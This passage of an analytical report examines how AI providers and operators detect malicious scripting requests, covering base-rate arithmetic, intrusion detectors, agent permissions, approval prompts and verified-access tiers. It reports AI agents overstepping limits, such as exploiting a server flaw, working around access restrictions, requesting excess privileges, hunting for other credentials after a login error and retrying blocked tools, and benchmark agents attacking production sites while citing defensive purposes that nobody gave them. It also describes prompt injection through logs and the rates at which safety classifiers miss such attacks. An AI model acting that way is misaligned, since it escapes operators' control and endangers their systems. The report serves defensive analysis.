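These figures also leave out many of the hardest cases. The labelling model worked through a fixed set of policy questions, and when they didn't lead to a clear answer for part of a conversation, it left that part unlabelled and the researchers excluded it from the scores. An administration script with no clear purpose could easily go unlabelled, so the monitor may be less accurate on the requests that most need good judgement.

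A long conversation also gives a classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each message, it would interrupt about 39% of legitimate 50-message conversations (1 − 0.99^50). Alfano and colleagues therefore set their alarm threshold by the share of whole conversations that the monitor wrongly flagged.

### The account's history

Because an attacker can spread a harmful task over harmless-looking requests, an account's full activity may reveal more than any single session. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) compared ways to detect this in 336 test cases. A detector that judged each session separately found 44.6% of the misuse. Their own method, which keeps a running record of the potentially harmful things a model has produced for each account, found 75%.

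The session-by-session detector was right in 96.2% of the cases it flagged, and the account-based method was right in about 95%, judging by its published scores. Joining each account's sessions found much more misuse with a small loss of precision. But the attacks in the test involved phishing and a homemade weapon, not administration scripts, and Isak and Dressman assumed that each attacker used only one account.

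The largest published set of account histories is less helpful for telling administrators from intruders, because Guru and colleagues studied only banned accounts. Calculating a likelihood ratio for a sign requires knowing how common it is among both attackers and legitimate users, and their data cover only known attackers.

A sign can separate dangerous attackers from minor ones without separating attackers from administrators. Among the banned accounts, remote logins were a mark of the highest-risk ones. But under 1.5% of the banned accounts used Claude with remote-login services, and the share of administrators who ask a model about those services may well be higher. If so, a question about remote login is weak evidence that the user is legitimate.

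A company also can't always rely on an account's history, because a new account has almost none and a stolen key is linked to its rightful owner's history.

### The target system

The target system can affect both how harmful a script would be and how suspicious the request is. In Linder and colleagues' comparison of startup scripts, fewer legitimate users would want the same technique on a network device than on Windows, so a request for it on the network device was better evidence of malice, though still not strong evidence.

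A target that doesn't fit the user's explanation can help identify a malicious request. For example, someone who says they look after a small office but wants a script for a bank's servers needs to explain the mismatch. In a chat, however, intruders can leave out the organisation's name. Administrators often do too, for confidentiality, so a missing name is very weak evidence of malice. An agent may be able to check the target before it acts.

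### Why most alarms can be false

The base rate is the share of all requests that are malicious. If it is very low, even an accurate classifier will raise mostly false alarms.

In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000,000 scripting requests are malicious. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
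| Legitimate | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are correct. If the company refused every flagged request, it would turn away 111 legitimate requests for each malicious one it stopped.

People often expect a much higher figure because they overlook the base rate, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because far more healthy people than sick people take the test.

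*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) applied this reasoning to networks and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the warning still applied two decades later, and that people in the field still had no clear idea how low a "low" false alarm rate needs to be. For half the alarms in the invented example to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 11,000 legitimate requests, instead of 1 in 100.

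The result depends just as much on the base rate. If 1 in 100 requests were malicious instead of 1 in 10,000, about 48% of the original classifier's alarms would be correct. The same classifier could therefore work well on a narrow group of suspicious requests but badly on all the requests a company receives.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra might flag legitimate activity and slow, pause or stop tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

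Ignoring the alarms would also be a mistake. In the example, a flagged request is about 90 times as likely to be malicious as a randomly chosen one. That is poor grounds for banning someone, but it may justify a second automated check. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a similar argument about hackers on a company's network. It proposes policies based on waiting times, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

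### Adding a second signal

The effect of a second check is easiest to calculate with odds, the ratio of malicious requests to legitimate ones. Each piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio.

In the invented example, the odds that a request is malicious start at 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. The classifier flags 90% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones, so its likelihood ratio is 90. After an alarm, the odds are 90 to 9,999, which gives the same 0.9% as before.

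Now suppose the request also shows a second, independent sign with a likelihood ratio of 100. The odds become 9,000 to 9,999, and the probability that the request is malicious rises to about 47%:

9,000 / (9,000 + 9,999) ≈ 0.47

If the second sign appears in 50% of malicious requests and 0.5% of legitimate ones, and the company requires both signs, it would flag 45 malicious requests and 50 legitimate ones. A flagged request would still be slightly more likely to be legitimate than malicious, even with two strong pieces of evidence against it. The company would have far fewer false alarms, but would miss 55 of the 100 malicious requests instead of 10.

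The calculation is valid only if the signs are independent within each group. For example, a legitimate request that shows the first sign must be no more likely than other legitimate requests to show the second. This is rarely true, because two checks often respond to the same feature of a request. A classifier may wrongly flag the wording of an administrator's request to test a company's defences, and a second classifier given the same words may well make the same mistake.

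Suppose the second sign still appears in 0.5% of all legitimate requests, but in 10% of those that the first classifier wrongly flagged. About 1,000 legitimate requests would then be flagged and also show the second sign, along with the same 45 malicious ones. Only 4% of these requests would be malicious, instead of 47%. The second sign has a likelihood ratio of 100 when used alone, but only 5 for requests the first classifier has already flagged.

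The same problem affects estimates of how many attacks several safeguards will stop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that multiplying the safeguards' failure rates assumes they fail independently, and that checks built on the same family of models fail together. Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if their mistakes are unrelated. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the combined miss rate is still 10%.

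Much of the evidence about intent comes from the user, who chooses the script, writes the explanation and controls their side of the conversation. A careful intruder can make all three look innocent. Other evidence, such as an account's past activity or what an agent finds on the machine, is more likely to be independent of the user. A company adding a second check will usually gain more from a new source of information than from another model reading the same text.

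### Detectors on defenders' machines

Defenders who look for living-off-the-land commands on their own networks have the same base-rate problem, with far larger numbers.

SENTINEL, which Shoeb and colleagues published in September 2026, labels Windows commands as malicious or benign. It combines four components. A language model represents each command's meaning, and a second component examines its individual characters. A third analyzes up to five commands from the same hour together, because a series can be suspicious even when no single command is. The fourth learns what benign commands look like and flags unusual commands for an analyst.

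The researchers collected 7,049 commands, of which 436 were malicious. Most of the benign commands came from six months of logs from 50 workstations, and the rest came from public administration scripts and automated system tasks. The malicious commands came from documented attacks, authorised attack exercises and known ways of misusing built-in programs.

The researchers tested SENTINEL on 100 commands they had set aside. Half came from public reports on Volt Typhoon, and half were benign commands that used the same programs. SENTINEL caught 94% of the malicious commands but wrongly flagged 10% of the benign ones. Its false alarm rate would probably be lower on everyday commands, because the researchers chose benign commands that resembled the attacks.

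SENTINEL still caught 81.8% of malicious commands at a much stricter alarm threshold, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% on validation data held out from the main collection. This result is more relevant for a busy network, but the validation set is too small to measure such a low rate well. It had only about 990 benign commands, so 0.1% corresponds to a single false alarm.

A detector can have high overall accuracy and still miss many malicious commands. BERT, an older language model used for comparison, was 99.29% accurate on the validation data but caught only 58% of the Volt Typhoon commands. Because about 94% of the commands in the main collection were benign, a detector that never raised an alarm would have been about 94% accurate on it.

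This imbalance in the validation data can't explain the whole drop in BERT's performance. BERT made only seven or eight errors on that data, so it must have caught at least 88% of the malicious commands in it. The Volt Typhoon commands must have been harder for it to recognise, and commands from the next campaign could be even harder.

*Detecting Fileless Cryptojacking in PowerShell Using AST-Enhanced CodeBERT Models* (Varlioglu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes another recent detector, which examines whole PowerShell scripts. The researchers trained a language model for code on a representation of each script's structure to find malicious scripts, including those that secretly mine cryptocurrency on a victim's computer. The model caught 96.6% of the malicious scripts, and 96.1% of its alarms were correct.

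The researchers prioritized catching malicious scripts because they considered a missed threat riskier than a false alarm. That is true of a single script, but too many false alarms can also lead analysts to miss threats. About half the scripts in the data were malicious, which makes the alarms look far more reliable than they would be on a real network.

### Whether the tests reflect real base rates

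The last column below shows estimates of how these detectors would perform if 1 in 10,000 commands or scripts were malicious. These estimates are calculated from the published error rates and are not results from the papers.

| Test | Malicious share of test data | Malicious items caught | Benign items flagged | Correct alarms at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL, Volt Typhoon commands | 50% | 94% | 10% | 0.1% |
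| SENTINEL, validation data, strict threshold | About 6% | 81.8% | 0.1% | 7.6% |
| Varlioglu and colleagues, PowerShell scripts | About 50% | 96.6% | About 4% | 0.2% |

Even 1 in 10,000 may be too high for an ordinary network, which could go for weeks without an intruder. The figures also hold only if the detectors do as well on new data as in the tests, which is optimistic. Shoeb and colleagues say that about a quarter of their malicious test commands resembled training examples, and that nobody has tested SENTINEL on a large organisation's data. They expect the component that flags unusual commands to raise thousands of alerts a day there unless it is recalibrated.

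Balanced data are still useful for training a detector and for testing whether it can recognise attacks at all. Malicious examples are also hard to get. Varlioglu and colleagues reviewed seven earlier PowerShell detectors, whose developers had between 100 and about 6,600 malicious samples. The best caught 99% of malicious scripts, but its developers had only 480 samples.

Google has tested a detector at real base rates by running it on its own computers. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the system, which first applies loose rules meant to miss very few attacks, though they also flag many harmless commands. A small machine-learning model then scores the flagged commands. Analysts investigate the highest-scoring ones, and the system learns from their conclusions.

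The researchers trained the living-off-the-land version on 20,000 commands that a language model had generated, half of them malicious. When they ran it on Google's systems, the numbers were very different:

| Stage | Average number per day |
|---|---|
| Recorded events | 6 billion |
| Events flagged by the loose rules | 2,000 |
| Events flagged by the model | 0.8 |
| Cases sent to an analyst | 0.15 |

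Analysts therefore received about one case a week. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the recorded events would have raised six million false alarms a day. The loose rules avoid many of these false alarms by leaving the model with a small group of commands in which attacks should be less rare.

But a small number of cases doesn't show that the system catches most attacks. The researchers chose the alarm threshold partly to keep the number of cases manageable, and a high enough threshold will do that for any detector. They also tested their models on a year of investigated cases, including harmless ones that closely resembled attacks. These cases are realistic, but they leave out any attack that nobody noticed.

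A longer experiment gives a better idea of how many alarms were correct. It tested two versions of a related detector, for commands that give an outsider control of a machine, on a year of Google's commands. The version with fixed training found 43 real cases and raised 107 false alarms, so 29% of its alarms were correct. The version that learned from analysts found the same 43 cases and 10 more, with 30 false alarms, so 64% of its alarms were correct. The researchers don't report this comparison for living-off-the-land attacks, and it can't count attacks that both versions missed.

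A more complete test would run a detector on several weeks of a network's full logs while an authorised team carried out attacks at times the analysts didn't know. The organisation could then count the false alarms per day and the attacks the detector missed.

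## When the AI runs the commands itself

Some commands in an organisation's logs now come from AI agents. Suppose an administrator asks an agent to find out why last night's backup failed. The agent reads the backup program's log, sees that the disk is full, deletes some large old files and runs the backup again. The administrator may see only a message that the backup now works.

A chatbot could have suggested the same deletion, but the administrator would have had to run the command and might have noticed that the folder was the finance department's archive. Unlike a chatbot, though, the agent can check whether copies of the files exist elsewhere before deleting them.

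### Whether running a script differs from writing one

One reason for stricter rules for running a script than for writing one is that the model causes the result directly. Another is that the effect of a command depends on where it runs. A clean-up script may be harmless on a test machine and disastrous on the server that holds customer records. A model that only writes the script can warn the user about this, but one that runs it should first check which machine it is on.

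A model trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation may also refuse them less reliably when it carries out tasks itself. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's early tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer found some kinds of misuse that were "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions". Those tests involved graphical programs, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that use a shell.

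The obvious objection to a model writing an inventory script but declining to run it is that the user can run it anyway. An intruder with a working account can paste the script into a terminal and within seconds have the same spreadsheet the model would have produced.

This objection is convincing for a short, finished script. It is weaker when each step depends on the result of the last, because nobody can write the whole script in advance. The user would have to copy every result back to the chatbot and understand enough to continue. Most people working that way failed challenges that agents have since solved in under an hour. The objection also leaves out honest administrators, who get a chance to read a script first if they have to run it themselves.

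A company could base its rules on how many decisions the user hands over to the model. If a model may write a read-only inventory script, forbidding it to run that script once on a machine the user already controls achieves little. The rules should be stricter when an agent pursues an open-ended goal across many machines, even if each command would be acceptable alone.

### Honest users and unauthorized actions

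An AI can take unauthorized actions even when its user is honest. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the user was, in effect, Anthropic itself. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Checking the user's identity would not have prevented any of these cases, which Anthropic says had minimal real-world impact.

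Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- It is overeager and goes further than the user would approve.
- It misjudges the effects, for example by treating a shared system as a test system.
- Someone has planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection.
- It pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice.

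The company's incident log has several examples of the first. One user told an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Another agent got a login error and began searching the system for other credentials. A security analyst who saw only the commands might well have suspected an intruder.

Prompt injection is a particular concern in administration because system logs often contain text from outsiders, such as usernames from failed logins. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation by the testing company Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models whose actions went through an automated check. With OpenAI's equivalent check, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic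 commissioned the evaluation, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its check.

### A benchmark of agents' refusals

Agents can inspect a target before they act, but they don't always use what they find. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, tested this with requests to look for security weaknesses in websites. The researchers, from the AI security company Gray Swan AI and Carnegie Mellon University, sorted targets into three categories:

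- Red targets, which an agent should always refuse to attack, are in government, healthcare, the power grid and transport.
- Green targets, which it should always accept, are clearly for practice, such as servers built for hacking competitions.
- Yellow targets are all the others, and the right answer depends on context.

The researchers ran eight models in OpenAI's Codex agent software, with no person approving commands. One condition used harmless dummy servers as targets. In another, the same 20 types of challenge appeared in realistic pages that the researchers had added to real organisations' websites, all in the red category. Each model attempted each challenge five times, so the percentages below are out of 100 runs.

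| Model | Refused on dummy servers | Refused in realistic settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused in every run with a harmless target and in none with a realistic one, the opposite of what the researchers wanted. Jones and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions depended almost entirely on the request and hardly at all on the target.

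Only 13 of GPT-5.2's 62 refusals came after it had examined the target. It also refused in every run on a dummy server, so many of its correct refusals may have been luck. Across all eight models, the agent checked the setting and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

At the hardest level, the researchers asked the models only to survey unmodified production websites and plan how to test them. Six models never refused. When the researchers showed the models what they had first seen of the target and asked about it, the models correctly identified a real production site in 44% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. Most had gone ahead anyway. This may be partly because planning a test does less harm than attacking a site. But in 69% of their explanations, the models cited a defensive purpose that the request had not given.

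These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. Running them all in Codex made the comparison more consistent, but Claude may act differently in Claude Code, which has its own instructions and safeguards. The researchers also describe their categories as a starting point. A hospital's own security tester could reasonably object to a rule of always refusing healthcare targets.

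The benchmark covers web vulnerabilities, not administration scripts, and its rule for red targets would work badly for administration, because administrators normally work on real production systems and hospitals need backups and user accounts too. An agent that inspects a server may learn that it belongs to a hospital, but this doesn't show whether the user works there. Inspection is more useful for finding targets that don't fit the user's explanation.

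### Limiting what an agent can reach

The operator (the organisation that deploys an agent) can limit the damage from a bad decision by giving the agent only the access its task requires, which is known as the principle of least privilege. This helps whether the decision came from a malicious user, a planted instruction or an honest mistake. The backup agent, for example, could be allowed to read logs and restart the backup program, but not to delete files.

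One drawback of limiting the agent's permissions is that someone has to work out what each task requires and keep the permissions up to date. The agent will also stop when a task requires something it isn't allowed to do. In the backup example, it would report the full disk and wait for a person, perhaps leaving the company without a backup for another night. Some administrative tasks, such as creating accounts, need powerful permissions however carefully the operator limits them.

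Letting the agent choose its own permissions would be risky. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check caught the mismatch. Narrow permissions also achieve little if the agent can read a file containing a password that grants broader access.

An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a stronger restriction because it separates the agent from the systems it could damage. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, since the operator must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. System administration often needs both. An operator can instead have the agent test a change on a copy of a server, then apply the tested script to the real one. The operator must pay for the copy and keep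 it similar enough to the real server for the test to be meaningful.

A sandbox can also give false confidence. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that automatically approving everything inside a sandbox works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company reviewed recent tests of its unreleased models and found several configuration errors that the models had used. None led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

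### Approving commands

An operator can also require an agent to ask a person before it runs a command. This restores the check that a chatbot user provides only if the person reads each request, which takes a lot of attention, and people soon stop reading. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

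An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at risk, so administrators might be more careful on systems they are responsible for. But the fall over a session suggests that fatigue matters too. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure.

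Many approval prompts are hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. For instance, a request to run a script may show only the script's name, not what the script will delete.

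Approving a plan may work better than approving each command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they do seem to read them. For the backup, the administrator could approve a plan to delete temporary files, and the agent would have to ask again before touching an archive.

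Anthropic now has an automated classifier approve most actions in Claude Code by default for many customers. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers rejected only six that it had allowed, so adding their reviews would have raised the share caught by just over half a percentage point.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because fewer interruptions make its product more useful. In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, the classifier missed 17% of the dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. There were only 52 such actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, the user might have asked for a "clean up"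 without agreeing to a permanent deletion.

In the same evaluation, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The rate could be higher for administrators, because the default rules block agents from installing scheduled jobs, changing shared resources and deploying to production systems, which can all be routine administration. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the user is working in. Administrators can list other trusted systems and set their own rules, but they then have to maintain both the list and the rules.

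*Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents are designed to look for another way when an action is denied. Claude Code instructs the agent to find a safer approach without evading the block, and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems. That review will be more useful if the agent rarely asks for approval and explains what the command will change.

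### Agents mistaken for intruders

Security software can mistake a legitimate agent for an intruder. Sophos's *When AI agents look like attackers* describes a week of alerts from Windows computers in June 2026. In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official Python website with a built-in Windows program that attackers often use for downloads. Sophos's software blocked the attempt. Codex tried several variations, then switched to a second built-in program, which the software also blocked.

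The download was legitimate, but trying other built-in tools after being blocked used to be a good sign of a human intruder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this behaviour once appeared in 30% of intruders' sessions and 0.1% of legitimate ones, a likelihood ratio of 300. If AI agents raised the legitimate share to 1%, the ratio would fall to 30, and the same alert would be much weaker evidence of an attack.

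Rules against credential theft accounted for 56% of the blocks that agents triggered, counted by machines affected. Many came from a browsing tool that decrypted data saved in the user's browser. Sophos considers that activity almost certainly benign but says its software was right to block it. A program that reads saved credentials can expose them whatever its purpose. The company says the overall change in its alerts is not yet large, and a single week of data can't show how quickly it is growing.

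Investigators can't always tell authorized work from an attack. The security company Elastic reports that in July 2026, commands run through Claude Code on a developer's Mac made a local program reachable from the internet, sent a password through the public link, and installed a startup item to keep the link working. Elastic left open whether this was a developer managing a private dashboard with an agent's help or someone setting up unauthorized access. Claude Code's signature shows only who made the software, so it can't identify who is directing it. Elastic advised analysts not to dismiss such alerts just because a trusted agent is involved.

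Better logs would help investigators tell an agent's actions from a person's. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey reported by ITPro, 68% of respondents said they couldn't accurately make that distinction. If an agent uses an administrator's account, its commands appear under the administrator's name. An operator can give each agent its own account and record the user's instruction, the agent's commands and any approvals together. An investigator could then see whether a person had asked for a deletion or the agent had done it without being asked.

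Giving an agent a separate account means more accounts to manage and more credentials to steal. The logs take up storage, may contain passwords or private data, and need someone to review them. An intruder who takes over the agent's account will appear in the logs as the agent. But a separate account makes unusual behaviour easier to notice, because an agent usually has a narrower job than an administrator. If a backup agent starts listing every user on the network, the operator has a good reason to stop it and investigate.

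## Blocking requests, verifying users and monitoring accounts

An agent's operator can limit what the agent reaches on a network. The model's provider has separate controls over everyone who uses the model through its service. Suppose an intruder with a stolen password asks a chatbot for three scripts over two days: one to list every computer on the network, one to run a command on all of them, and one to delete the logs of that command.

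### From a refusal to a ban

The first safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing credentials. The model can read the whole conversation, but it will probably write the inventory script because nothing in that request distinguishes the intruder from an administrator. It may well refuse to delete the logs.

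A real-time classifier checks the exchange separately from the model. OpenAI says its system-level safeguards can block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model. A classifier usually has little information that the model lacks, although some, such as Reflection AI's monitor, also use the model's internal activations. The main advantage of a classifier is that the company can adjust it without retraining the model, or relax it for selected accounts.

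System-level safeguards overlap with the model's own refusals. When OpenAI removed the safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of advanced attack requests it completed rose only from 1.5% to 2% (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026), because the model itself still refused. The safeguards may matter more when a user has talked the model out of refusing.

Account review can connect requests made on different days. The inventory script looks much more suspicious once a reviewer knows that the same account later asked how to delete logs. But this only works if the company has kept the conversations. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that the company might limit its most permissive models for customers with zero data retention, meaning OpenAI doesn't store their requests and answers. OpenAI also has less information about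 people who use its models through another company's platform.

Human review is also slower than a classifier. Some intrusions with the ARTEX framework reached privileged access in under three hours, so a reviewer who reads an alert the next morning may be too late to stop the attack.

The company can then warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. A restriction makes sense when the evidence is uncertain, because it harms an honest user less than a ban. A warning gives an administrator the chance to tell support, for example, that the logs came from a test machine. Anthropic calculated its risk score only for accounts it had already banned, so the score doesn't help with this decision. If the requests came through a stolen API key, banning the account would punish the victim, so the company should cancel the key and tell its owner.

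### Anthropic's three tiers

Verified access means looser restrictions for users whose identity and work the AI company has checked. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic introduced three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, developing attack tools and exploits | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
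| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity and describe their security work. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation provides its legal name, address and registration number.

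Red Team Access requires more evidence. An in-house team must show that its company has an established security program, for example with a recognised certificate, and give evidence of its own skills, such as professional certifications. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm can qualify with one strong credential, such as an industry accreditation. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

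Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants have to show that they are allowed to test systems such as power grids or interbank payment networks, and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Most companies that defend critical infrastructure don't need this tier.

The security requirements also rise with each tier. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password, and new API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the login method must resist phishing, and long-lived keys won't be allowed. Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant logins, along with background checks, limits on outbound network connections and devices that the organisation controls. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices.

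Program participants must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the program internally without allowing retention. This keeps their work more private but leaves Anthropic with less evidence if activity on one of their accounts starts to resemble an intruder's.

No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, or any request with a stated malicious intent.

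### OpenAI's path from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only program. In April, OpenAI began expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also offered a few vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse security work less often.

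By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Most people used GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Classifiers blocked verified defenders' requests less often, and a small group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as penetration testing. OpenAI said its safeguards for verified defenders still blocked malicious activity such as credential theft, stealth and persistence.

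Trusted Access then became part of Daybreak, which OpenAI describes as combining its models, security tools and partners. In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Under Daybreak Blue, some general-purpose models refuse fewer requests for defensive work. Daybreak Red also gives organisations specialised models for authorised penetration testing and exploit development.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards for Blue users, and only Red reduces refusals on these models. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for logging in. Approved users of either tier keep the standard safeguards until they or their organisation turn Daybreak on.

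OpenAI's newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, requires separate approval even for organisations with Red access. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI at first limited it to a small number of customers because of fears that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This could matter even with honest users, since penetration testers in the trial by Yu and colleagues attacked many more targets without permission when they had an agent.

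### An administrator, an incident responder and a penetration tester

An ordinary administrator who wants an inventory or logon script shouldn't need verification from either company. Both allow routine administration, and Anthropic advises organisations to give special access only to employees who do security or closely related work.

Verification is meant for security work, so it is a poor remedy when a classifier wrongly blocks the administrator's logon script. Even if the administrator were approved, the classifier might still misclassify the script as malicious persistence and block it. A classifier that made fewer mistakes would help the administrator more.

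An incident responder might find an unfamiliar PowerShell script on a server and want to know what it does. Without verification, the responder can use Claude to triage the alert, but a classifier may interrupt the malware analysis. Defense Access covers this work, and so does Daybreak Blue on the models it applies to. The responder should apply before an incident, because even a two-day review is slow during a break-in. Responders from an outside firm also need separate approval from Anthropic to work on a client's systems, which takes about a week.

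A penetration tester might have a client's permission to test how far an intruder could get with one stolen password. The test involves lateral movement, which Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block for ordinary users. Without verification, the tester can still ask for help reviewing the client's code or fixing known problems. Defense Access doesn't include penetration testing, so the tester needs Red Team Access, plus approval for client work. OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak Red. Freelancers can't apply for either as individuals, even with good references.

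### Whether verification is worth its costs

Verifying users adds evidence that an intruder can't create just by rewording a request. In a hypothetical example, a company receives 10,000 requests for lateral movement scripts, and 1,000 of them are malicious. Verified users send 60% of the legitimate requests but only 1% of the malicious ones.

| | Legitimate | Malicious | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
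| Verified users | 5,400 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Everyone else | 3,600 | 990 | 22% |

Without verification, the company would have to answer all 10,000 requests, refuse them all, or rely on much weaker signs of intent. If it helps only verified users, it stops 99% of the malicious requests and answers most of the legitimate ones. But it also refuses 3,600 legitimate requests, so the policy is much easier to justify for lateral movement than for inventory scripts, which are less dangerous and which far more people need.

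The effect of restricting access depends on who can get verified. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that restricted access favours companies that can afford compliance contracts and leaves independent maintainers of open-source software exposed. This criticism is fair for GPT-6 Cyber but less so for the lower tiers, because individual maintainers can apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan. According to *Daybreak*, OpenAI is also offering defenders $1 billion in credits.

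Credits don't help someone who isn't eligible. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the applicant to share its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are understandable, but they can exclude an honest and skilled team because of where it works.

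The criteria also leave room for judgement. In April, OpenAI said it wanted to rely on "clear, objective criteria" and avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access. The factors it now considers include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which a large security vendor can show more easily than a school's IT department.

Verified users also give up some privacy. Besides identity documents, the company may hold conversations containing network maps, passwords and details of unfixed flaws. Security teams may have promised their clients to keep this information confidential.

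A verified account is also more valuable to a thief. If intruders in the example sent 10% of their requests through verified accounts instead of 1%, the company would help with 100 malicious requests instead of 10. Physical security keys and short-lived API keys make verified accounts harder to misuse. One attacker in Anthropic's September cases used a stolen API key for about three weeks, and a weekly expiry would have ended that sooner. But a security key mainly protects the login, so it may not stop an intruder who controls a computer where an approved user is already logged in.

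Strong account security can also lock out honest users. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key for an individual Daybreak account may lose the account permanently, and OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the protection.

Organisations can limit the damage by giving people only the tiers they need. Anthropic recommends this, but its Team plans don't allow it, because approval applies to every user on the plan. A small company on a Team plan therefore can't approve its one security specialist without loosening the safeguards for the sales department.

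### Complaints and the companies' replies

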